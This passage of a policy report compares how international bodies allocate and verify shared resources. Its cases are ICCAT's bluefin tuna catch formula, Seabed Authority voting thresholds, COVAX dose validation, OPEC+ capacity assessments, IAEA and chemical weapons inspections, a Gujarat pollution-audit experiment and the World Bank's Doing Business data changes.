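None of these studies covers a resource with military uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency could have provided a test if it had become a large supplier of nuclear material, but that role stayed small.

The results might not carry over to enriched uranium or large amounts of computing power. Governments would probably lobby harder for these than for carbon credits, and their rivals would have more reason to object. A board member loses little when another country registers a weak wind project, and registering it doesn't use up anyone else's allowance. The member could lose more by approving a rival's request for something scarce and dangerous. A seat may then be more useful for keeping the resource from others than for getting it. Britain and the United States used their seats on the Oil-for-Food committee this way when they put holds on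 goods that Iraq might have used for weapons.

Studies that count what council members received would miss much of that effect, especially if a country never applied because it expected a refusal. Secrecy would make the effect even harder to detect. Flues and colleagues could compare the carbon board's decisions on methodologies with the expert panel's advice because the panel published its recommendations. If applications, advice and reasons were all classified, an outsider could not tell a member's favouritism from a sound judgement about security.

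## Rules that limit the council's say over allocation

Barring an interested government from a vote leaves much of its influence in place, so some bodies have taken part of the decision away from the council. The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, calculates its total catch with a formula that members chose in advance. The International Seabed Authority's treaty makes it hard for the council to overrule expert advice on mining. COVAX, which shared out vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, had independent experts check each distribution. The oil exporters in OPEC+ have brought in outside firms to estimate how much each member can produce.

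### A formula for bluefin tuna

ICCAT's members used to set catch limits for eastern bluefin tuna above scientific advice, and their fleets caught still more. In 2008, independent reviewers commissioned by ICCAT reported that members were under-reporting, misreporting or not reporting Mediterranean catches. According to ENN's *Collapsing fishery gets tuna commission a blast from own review*, the reviewers cited an estimated catch of up to 60,000 tonnes in 2007 and said the management of the fishery was "widely regarded as an international disgrace". Greenpeace quotes a passage in which they called for fishing in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean to stop until every country complied with ICCAT's rules. In November 2008, members instead agreed on a quota almost 50 percent above the recommended level, which an adviser at the International Union for Conservation of Nature called "incredibly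 shortsighted" (IUCN 2008).

Management then improved, particularly for eastern bluefin, according to a second review described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016). In 2022 members adopted a management procedure, a formula that uses data on the fish to set a catch limit every three years. In the text that created it, ICCAT (2022) acknowledged that members had often struggled to agree on catches and that poor data had made it hard for scientists to give robust advice.

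Members agreed on the goals along with the formula. Each stock should have at least a 60 percent chance of being healthy, and at most a 15 percent chance of falling below a danger level. Catches should be as high as those limits allow and should not change too abruptly. Scientists tested candidate formulas on 48 models of the stocks, with 48 simulations of each model over 30 years. The one that members chose works like this:

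1. Scientists combine five measures of abundance on each side of the Atlantic into one index, and average it over three years. An index of 1 means that the fish are about as plentiful as in a set of reference years.
2. When the index is 1 or higher, the raw catch limit is proportional to it. Below 1, the raw limit falls with the square of the index, so an index of 0.5 gives a quarter of the catch allowed at 1.
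3. The new limit is the old limit × √(raw limit ÷ old limit), which softens any change. It can rise by no more than 20 percent and fall by no more than 35 percent, or 10 percent in the first cycle.
4. The old limit stays if the change would be less than 1,000 tonnes in the east or 50 tonnes in the west.

The eastern limit rose by 19.3 percent in 2025, so the raw limit must have been about 42 percent above the old one (1.193² ≈ 1.42). The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from CCSBT (2023), a report by an observer from the commission for southern bluefin tuna, and the latest figures come from ICCAT.

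| Years | Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, tonnes | Western Atlantic, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the formula | 36,000 | 2,726 |
| 2023–2025 | 40,570 | 2,726 |
| 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 3,081.6 |

The recovery can't be credited to the formula, because it was well under way before 2022. The formula also hasn't been seriously tested, because it has not yet required a cut. Members may be less willing to follow it when it requires them to catch a third less.

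The commission must adopt the result unless its scientific committee identifies "exceptional circumstances", so governments can't invoke that exception on their own. The southern bluefin commission (CCSBT) has a similar clause. Its scientists recently found that an unusually high estimate of catch rates for 2025 counted as exceptional, but they judged the risk to the stock to be low and kept their advice of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029. CCSBT members accepted that advice.

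Some choices in ICCAT's formula are not purely scientific. The formula normally weights each abundance measure by its reliability, but the designers tripled the weights of three western measures, from American, Canadian and Japanese data, to avoid a steep drop in catches in the 2030s. That may be a reasonable way to protect fishers from a sudden loss, but a government that wants a larger catch can now argue about weights and data instead of the catch itself. It will have regular chances to do so, because ICCAT must review the formula by 2028 and every six years after that.

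The formula also leaves the division among countries to negotiation. World Fishing reported that the European Union gained 3,661 tonnes in 2025, for a total of 25,164. Its share of the eastern limit still fell from 53 to 52 percent, and Europêche, which represents the EU fishing industry, complained that its members had received less than they expected. Mauritania, Namibia, Panama and Senegal entered the fishery for the first time. Norway negotiated a larger share, 0.95 percent of the total, according to Baird Maritime's *Norway increases Atlantic bluefin tuna fishing quota for 2026*. The rising total made these changes easier, because a country could accept a smaller share and still catch more fish.

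The ICCAT deal on bluefin tuna quotas needed the consent of all 55 members, according to The Log's *U.S. Wins Historic Bluefin Tuna Quota Increase at ICCAT Meeting*. The United States also won further talks on how eastern and western fish mix, which could change the ratio between the two catch limits. A coalition of conservation groups and companies complained in World Fishing's *ISSF* that the long bargaining had delayed other reforms.

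Pacific countries had more trouble agreeing on a rule, according to Fishnews' *Страны — добытчики тунца пришли к компромиссу* (2026). In July 2026 they discussed a Japanese proposal to set bluefin quotas automatically from the state of the stock. Mexico objected late in the talks, fearing that Japan and other western Pacific countries could catch more than originally planned. South Korea then demanded a new division between countries, while Japan wanted to keep the old proportions.

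Under the compromise of 20 November, the quotas of Japan and Taiwan for large fish would each rise by 25 percent. South Korea's would rise by 76 percent, from 501 to 880 tonnes, partly because it would receive unused quota from 2025. Fishing nations can usually make a good guess at who will gain from a rule, which makes it harder to agree on one.

### A high threshold for overruling experts

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters and must approve a plan of work before anyone can mine there. Its expert Legal and Technical Commission reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to the 36-member council. A 1994 agreement makes a favourable recommendation very hard to overturn. The council can reject the plan only with two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority in each of its four chambers, according to *Towards the abyss*.

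If all 36 members vote, rejection takes at least 24 votes. The requirement for each chamber can be much harder to meet. Three of the chambers, which represent major consumers, investors and exporters of minerals, have only four members each. Two governments in one of them could therefore save a plan that the other 34 opposed.

Delay also favours the applicant. A plan counts as approved if the council does not act within 60 days, although a majority of the members present can extend the deadline (Greenpeace International, 2023). If the commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the special threshold does not apply, and the council can still approve the plan under its ordinary voting rules.

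The threshold protects an investor with a sound plan from a hostile political majority. Critics object that it moves the politics to the commission, which works largely in private. States nominate the commission's members and the council elects them. A government that wants a plan approved may get more from a sympathetic expert than from a seat on the council. The commission also does the work of a separate economic planning commission, which gives a small group of experts even more influence.

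The council's limited say became an urgent issue when a member state announced that it would sponsor a mining application after July 2023. The Authority had not finished its rules on mining, but the 1994 agreement required the council to consider the application anyway, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2023). If the commission had recommended approval, mining could have started even if most of the council opposed it.

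Many delegations supported avoiding the threshold by having the council instruct the commission either to make no recommendation for or against a plan or only to list factors for the council to consider. Either instruction would restore ordinary voting without a treaty amendment. Opponents of mining had good reason to want this while the rules were unfinished. But if the council can tell its experts not to make a recommendation, it can avoid any threshold that depends on one, and supporters of mining could use the same method against stricter experts.

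The dispute has also moved outside the Authority. In April 2025 The Metals Company, the firm behind the expected application, applied for a mining permit under American law. The United States has never joined the Authority, so neither the commission nor the council can vote on that permit.

In 2026 the commission still had trouble getting its members to take part. At its meeting in February and March, 33 of the 41 members attended, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026). The commission considered that a significant increase, although two members had resigned. In the chair's report (International Seabed Authority, 2026), it again asked governments to give their nominees enough time and resources to attend. At the next meeting, in June and July, 30 members attended in person and three joined working groups remotely,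 according to Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority’s Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight* (2026).

Governments can rarely overrule the experts, but they still control much of the time and money the experts need. A high threshold for overruling the experts would be easier to defend if the commission published its reasons and outside bodies nominated some of its members.

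### Independent checks on vaccine shares

COVAX bought COVID-19 vaccines and shared them among countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. Donors funded doses for 92 low- and middle-income economies, according to WHO.

When doses became available, a taskforce from WHO and Gavi calculated how many each country should receive. A Canadian official, whose remarks appear on openparliament.ca, described an algorithm that accounted for each country's need, existing coverage, ability to use the doses and vaccine preferences. A country could decline a particular vaccine, and the doses would go elsewhere.

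The taskforce sent each proposal to the Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group. Its twelve members served in a personal capacity, according to WHO's *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access* (2021). Their main job was to validate the proposed volumes for each country, under terms of reference reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVAX* (2021). They could refuse to validate a distribution but did not draw up their own. They published decisions in 2021, listed in WHO's *Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group (IAVG)*, so outsiders could see what they had approved.

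Governments had less say over national shares here than at ICCAT or OPEC+. The group was less independent of WHO, which had set it up and helped to write the proposals it checked. Such a check can catch errors or favouritism in the calculation, but it is less likely to correct bad criteria, because the reviewers start from the criteria they are given.

The main problem was that the group could only check how COVAX divided the doses it had. In its December 2021 statement, WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022*, the group wrote that COVAX was meant to be the world's main distributor of COVID-19 vaccines, with the group as its referee. Instead, it wrote, rich nations "largely sidestepped" the scheme, hoarded doses for their own populations and made their own deals.

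Manufacturers could make only a limited number of doses in 2021, so every early order from a rich government pushed COVAX further back in the queue. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses that year but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. India's suspension of vaccine exports also contributed to the shortfall.

A rule that participants could buy only through COVAX would have kept more doses in the pool. Rich governments would probably have refused to join, since their voters were waiting for vaccines. A limit on separate purchases until every country had covered its health workers might have been easier to accept, but states would have had to agree to it before trials showed that any vaccine worked.

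### Outside estimates of oil capacity

OPEC+, which consists of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, Russia and other allies, limits its members' oil output to support prices. Each member's quota starts from a baseline, so when all members cut by the same percentage, those with higher baselines can pump more. Iraq, for example, says it can produce 5.2 million barrels a day, while outside assessors put the figure at about 4.92 million. After a 10 percent cut, a baseline set at Iraq's figure would let it pump about 250,000 more barrels a day than one set at the assessors' figure.

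In November 2025 ministers approved annual assessments of what each member can produce, to set baselines from 2027. According to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), a member's "maximum sustainable production capacity" is the average maximum output that it can reach within 90 days and keep up for a full year, including planned maintenance. Members can have their figures updated every year.

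The group already relied on analysts and the trade press to estimate how much oil members pumped, because members had long disputed each other's figures. Capacity is harder to estimate than output. By late 2025, members had not pumped freely for more than five years (Reuters report in MyJoyOnline, 2025).

The same report names DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Dallas consultancy, as the planned assessor for 19 of the 22 members. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under US sanctions, objected to an American firm. The sanctions might also have prevented it from working there. OPEC+ expected to use an Indian firm for Russia and Venezuela. Iran's baseline would depend on outside estimates of its average output from August to October 2026. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026) later reported that Iran had relied on domestic data.

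These exceptions helped get an agreement, but they make the results harder to compare. Output during a few months of war could greatly understate what Iran can produce, while Iran's own data could overstate it. Saudi Arabia's rivals might also question the choice of DeGolyer, which audited the reserves of the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, before its share sale in 2019. There is no sign that this earlier work affected the estimates, and a firm without such experience might not have been able to do the job.

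The deadline for the first assessment slipped from September to mid-November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ delays oil capacity review after Iran war disrupts expansion plans* (2026). The American and Israeli war on Iran had disrupted projects to expand production across the Middle East, and some members had not supplied the data that the consultants needed. The United Arab Emirates, which had expanded its capacity and wanted a larger quota, left the group in May without waiting for the result.

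Iraq also threatened to leave if its figure was too low, then withdrew the threat. When the result arrived, Iraq's oil minister wrote to OPEC to reject it. Other evidence suggests the consultants were not especially harsh. Iraq reported pumping almost 4.9 million barrels a day in October, but OPEC's outside sources put its output at 4.491 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*.

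On 29 November ministers endorsed the results as the reference for 2027 baselines. TASS's *OPEC+ Maximum Sustainable Production Capacity assessment to be over by April 2027* (2026) reports that the ministers also let several members continue discussions with the consultants until the end of March, and postponed the output decision to 6 June 2027 unless market conditions allowed an earlier one. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) reports that the ministers' statement did not include the national results or name the objectors. Without the figures and methods, outsiders can't tell whether any changes made by March correct errors or give in to pressure.

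The day after the meeting, Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy said Iraq was negotiating for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, well above even the capacity it claimed. Iraq's oil ministry called its position on the assessment "purely technical" and denied any dispute with Saudi Arabia, according to Mint's *Saudi minister says OPEC not ‘breaking up’* (2026).

Postponing the decision has little effect for now, because many members can't reach their quotas. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026) reports that Russia pumped 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimates that the 17 members with quotas will probably produce about 2 million barrels a day less than their combined target in the first quarter of 2027, according to Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d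 surplus in early 2027* (2026). The baselines will matter more once the war damage is repaired and quotas restrict output again.

Linking quotas to capacity also gives members a reason to build more capacity than the group wants them to use, even though the group exists to limit supply. The Saudi energy minister praised the new process for rewarding countries that invest in production.

### Where the bargaining reappears

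| Rule | What it removes from bargaining | Where bargaining reappears |
|---|---|---|
| ICCAT's catch formula | The total catch, for three years at a time | National shares, data and weights, and reviews of the formula |
| The Seabed Authority's override threshold | Most chances to reject a plan that experts support | Nominations to the expert commission, and instructions to it |
| COVAX's independent validation | The division of doses already in the pool | Separate purchases that keep doses out of the pool |
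| OPEC+'s capacity assessments | Part of the estimate behind each baseline | The choice of assessor, the data, challenges to the results, and the final quotas |

COVAX did the most to limit governments' say over national shares, and it had the least control over supply. The two may be connected, since a government can more easily accept a strict sharing rule if it can get the resource elsewhere. An international pool of computing power would have the same weakness if rich states could buy their own chips. In ICCAT and OPEC+, which limit their members' total catch or oil output, governments have kept the final decision over how to divide the total.

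A body could combine these rules by having outside assessors measure the inputs and a formula turn them directly into national shares. The coffee agreement's formula came close to this, but small exporters grew angry about their shares. A formula therefore needs regular revision, and members bargain again each time. Long intervals between revisions give members some certainty but also give a fast-growing producer more reason to leave. The United Arab Emirates has raised its oil output to record levels since it left OPEC, which makes it harder for the remaining members to dismiss Iraq's demands.

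## Access, payment and control of findings in audits

Formulas, expert reviews and capacity estimates all depend on honest reporting. Iraq's claims about its oil output and the tuna fleets' catch reports differed widely from outside estimates, and an independent audit can help settle such disputes. But the state or company under audit usually decides who gets access, and it may also pay the auditor or put pressure on the people who edit the results.

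### What nuclear inspectors can see

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a safeguards agreement that follows the IAEA's model text. The agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The state keeps accounts of this material and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the accounts with their own measurements, cameras and seals.

For the main calculation, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. A plant that started with 500 kilograms of uranium, received 100 and shipped 80 should have 520. If inspectors measure 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The Agency must also give the figure's margin of error, because imprecise measurement alone could explain a small gap.

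The method works only for material that the state has declared. The agreement obliges the state to declare all its material, and gives the Agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of it. But the Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must avoid undue interference in the state's nuclear work. For the first two decades, inspectors therefore went mainly to declared sites.

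The Agency also needs the state's consent for each inspector, and the state can object at any time, even to someone who has worked there for years. The Agency then has to propose a replacement. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors. The IAEA already had almost the same rule in 1961.

A government has legitimate reasons to want this power. Inspectors see sensitive industrial sites, and one of them might be working for a hostile intelligence service. But the model agreement doesn't require the state to give a reason, so the state can also use this power against inspectors because they are too effective.

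### How Iraq hid its programme

Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. According to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, Iraq served four terms on the Board of Governors between 1980 and 1991, almost without a break. It was therefore helping to govern the agency that inspected it while secretly trying to build a nuclear bomb.

A British minister told parliament that inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's declared sites during this period and reported no significant diversion (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 November 1991 vol 198 cc524-5W*, 1991). After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers to search, and they soon found undeclared factories for enriching uranium by two methods.

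The Board discussed the findings on 12 September 1991, and the record appears in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). The French governor listed what Iraq had hidden:

- about 100 tonnes of natural uranium as uranium dioxide
- 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium as uranium tetrachloride
- about 500 grams of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to an average of 4 percent
- three grams of plutonium, which Iraq had made by irradiating 46 fuel pins

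Three grams of plutonium is far too little for a weapon, and Germany's governor said the Agency might have exempted it from safeguards if Iraq had reported it. The Board was worried because Iraq had made the plutonium in a facility under safeguards. Inspectors had therefore missed a violation at a site they visited, as well as a whole programme at unvisited sites.

Iraq's governor took part in the debate about Iraq. He called the accusations guesswork, said Iraq had handed over everything it knew, and asked why nobody had questioned the American bombing of Iraqi nuclear facilities. This did little to help him, because the Board had already condemned Iraq in July and reported it to the Security Council. Nothing in the debate suggests that Iraq had used its seat on the Board to keep inspectors away, and it had little need to, because inspectors had no routine access to the places where it was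 hiding things.

Some governments had suspected more than the inspectors could prove. Britain had raised concerns about a covert programme several times before January 1991, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 22 April 1991 vol 189 c290W* (1991). An IAEA account of the first post-war inspections says that the Agency had no hard information about secret sites. National sources held the little that existed and now passed on "sanitized versions". Inspectors who look for undeclared sites need such information, so they depend on the few governments with good intelligence services. Those governments can choose what to share and about whom.

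Canada's governor warned the Board not to expect the same success next time. He said the Security Council had united against Iraq because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost, and that a future violator might not be so isolated.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Member states responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), the preparations took place between 1991 and 1996. A committee of states then negotiated the text, and the Board approved it in 1997.

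A state with a protocol must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges, and describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit places outside the declared facilities, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of enriched uranium, which are hard to remove completely. The protocol also speeds up the approval of inspectors, who are accepted unless the state objects within three months.

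The protocol makes it much harder to hide a programme like Iraq's, but no state has to sign it. Iraq's protocol came into force only in 2012. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

### Iran's refusal of inspectors

For many years, Iran has used its right to reject inspectors. In 2010 it objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there, saying their reports were wrong. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, replied that he had full confidence in their "professionalism and impartiality", according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010).

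In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more IAEA inspectors. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said this removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors for Iran, including enrichment experts. He called the step disproportionate and unprecedented but conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" it. Two months later he described it as a "very serious blow" to the Agency's work (Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023)).

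Iran's foreign ministry said it was excluding inspectors in retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran was therefore punishing the inspectors for what four governments had done on the IAEA's Board. The IAEA could still send other inspectors, so the number of inspections need not have fallen, but the replacements would have known less about what to look for.

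A much longer interruption began in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency, which took effect in early July. According to the Russian magazine Profile, the authorities cited danger to their staff and facilities, and accused the Agency of bias and of failing to condemn the attacks. Under an arrangement made in Cairo that September, inspectors returned to several undamaged sites (Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*). Iran says a hostile Board resolution, backed by the European governments, then ended the arrangement.

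The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September. That month the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

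By November the Agency could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material were (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026)). It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the June 2025 strikes began, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

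### Iran's charge of bias

In a September 2026 note published by Mehr News Agency, Iran says that the Agency has reopened questions it had already settled on technical grounds and given in to pressure from certain states, and that Grossi has made political statements that help Iran's enemies. A second note, published by IRIB News in November, says that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. It adds that because the United States sits on the Board, it will inevitably learn what inspectors find and could use the information to choose targets.

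The fear that inspection findings could be used for targeting deserves to be taken seriously. The model agreement bars the Agency from publishing what inspectors learn but lets it give specific information to the Board where necessary, and one Board member has twice bombed the sites in question. In November the US State Department also offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied in a letter that his staff would try to protect confidential information, but this assurance did not cover the governments that read their reports.

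The Agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. It has asked Iran for gradual technical steps and says it could resume work at short notice. The United States, France, Germany and Britain say that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. Russia and China agree with Iran that full inspections must wait for an end to attacks and threats (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026)).

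Iran's argument explains why it might withhold the location of its uranium during a war, but not why it removed inspectors in 2023, almost two years before the first strikes. Even if Grossi should have condemned the attacks, his silence is not evidence that his inspectors measured anything wrongly. His candidacy for UN secretary-general did make the charge of bias harder to dismiss, because the United States could have vetoed him. But Russia and China could have vetoed him too, so he had reasons to please both sides.

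An inspection agency could reduce the risk by giving council members quantities and conclusions but no building plans or coordinates, unless the council voted to see them. Members would then have to trust the staff more. A state at war might still refuse, but it would have a weaker excuse.

The safeguards agreement contains one useful protection against obstruction. The Board can act if the Agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material, so it doesn't need proof of a diversion. If it did, a state could avoid any adverse finding by keeping inspectors out. The September referral relied on the same principle, that a lack of access is itself a serious problem. But the Security Council now has to decide what to do, and Russia and China can veto a resolution there.

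### Inspections that go ahead unless the council stops them

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule on access. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The director-general passes the request on at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention (IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*). Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in this decision.

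Stopping an inspection takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes. If both countries in the dispute have seats, only 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can prevent the inspection from being stopped by voting for it or abstaining. At the IAEA, by contrast, a special inspection of an undeclared site requires either the state's agreement or a Board decision that the state may ignore.

The convention also limits a state's power to reject inspectors. A state can object to individuals on the OPCW's list, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once a state receives notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team. Under the same rule, Iran could still have rejected the IAEA's enrichment experts in 2023, but the Agency would have had a month to finish its most urgent work and train replacements.

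No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the procedure suggests some possible reasons. Only a state, not the director-general, can make a request. The accuser must name a site and describe its concern, which may reveal where its intelligence came from. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. They could find nothing even if the suspicion was correct, because chemicals are easier to move than a reactor and the accused state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before it must let them inside the perimeter. The accused state could also respond by requesting an inspection of a military site that the accuser would rather not show.

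The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers milder options. Under *CWC Treaty Article 09*, a government can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation. If that doesn't resolve its doubts within 60 days, it can call for a special session of all members. In Syria, members used a fact-finding team and then investigators with a separate mandate.

The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, though nobody can measure how many. The procedure would probably get more use if governments didn't have to accuse each other to start it. The secretariat could choose a few sites at random each year from a list that includes undeclared ones, and the Council could keep its power to stop an abusive choice. A visit would then imply no suspicion. States would probably resist, since random selection would expose their own sensitive sites as well as their rivals'.

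### When the plant pays its auditor

Access achieves little if the auditor has a reason to report good news. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which they choose and pay. Auditors visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper one would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

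Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit audits. They randomly put 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

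1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

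Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants in the old system to compare auditors' honesty between the two groups. "Just below the limit" in the table means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal maximum.

| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
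| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

In the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors seem to have chosen figures just below the limit to satisfy the regulator without looking too good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

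Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where a central fund paid them. The improvement therefore came largely from changing the firms' incentives, not only from hiring more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. For one common measure of water quality, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, at plants where the legal limit was 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

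The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants also raised the estimated average reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings.

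The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Without checks, higher pay would probably have done little, since an auditor could have kept the money and gone on inventing figures, and random assignment would have left lazy auditors undetected. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300, but they warn that over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might collude with the auditors.

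### Why states are harder to audit than factories

Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a factory's electricity. No international body has comparable power over a large state, so more honest reports might not change that state's behaviour. A factory also can't change its regulator's budget or vote on who runs it, as a state can with an international body.

Central payment seems the easiest part to copy, and the IAEA already funds ordinary inspections from members' dues. A state therefore can't reward a lenient inspector by hiring that person again. But it can still refuse a strict one, which has some of the same effect as letting a factory dismiss its auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if a state could keep rejecting inspectors until it got one it liked, so refusals would need a limit. For example, a state could be allowed to refuse one in ten of the people on the list, with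 an independent panel reviewing any further refusals.

Repeat checks are also harder for an international agency than they were in Gujarat, where a second team could turn up unannounced a few days later. A state can refuse a second visit as easily as the first, and few people are qualified to inspect a centrifuge plant. An agency could partly avoid these problems by splitting samples on the first visit and sending them to several laboratories without saying where they came from. This would check the laboratory work, but not whether the inspector took the sample in the right place.

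The Gujarat results should carry over better where private firms audit companies, or where a body like OPEC+ hires consultants to assess its members, because these firms can lose clients and a central fund can pay them instead of the client. A council that controls the fund could still reward assessors who please its strongest members, so the people who assign and pay the auditors also need protection.

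### How the World Bank changed its rankings

Even honest measurements can be altered before publication. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their positions. In June 2020, staff reported irregularities internally. That August, the Bank paused publication and began to review late changes to the data in the previous five reports, as it announced in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020).

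It then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, described changes for four countries:

| Edition | Country | What changed | Effect |
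|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Better scores for starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes | Rank of 78 instead of 85 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | An extra point for legal rights, and less time needed to comply with value added tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Less time for value added tax, to match the Saudi change | None on its overall rank |
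| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Reforms in three areas no longer counted | Lost nearly two points and its place among the most improved |

The Bank was negotiating a capital increase in 2017 and needed China's support. Senior Chinese officials complained repeatedly about their country's rank. Machen and colleagues did not accuse them of anything improper, since many governments lobbied over the report. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China was doing and discussed ways to improve the result. After staff had sent the report to the printer, the aides asked about including Hong Kong's data in China's score, which would have raised China to 70th.

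Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the Hong Kong idea for political reasons, according to the investigators. Staff next considered scoring China only on the better of its two cities, Beijing or Shanghai, but that would also have lifted rival countries. So a small group looked for individual figures that they could plausibly question and that affected only China. They changed three, which left China at the same rank as the year before. Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva and one of the report's founders, replied "Excellent work" and approved publication.

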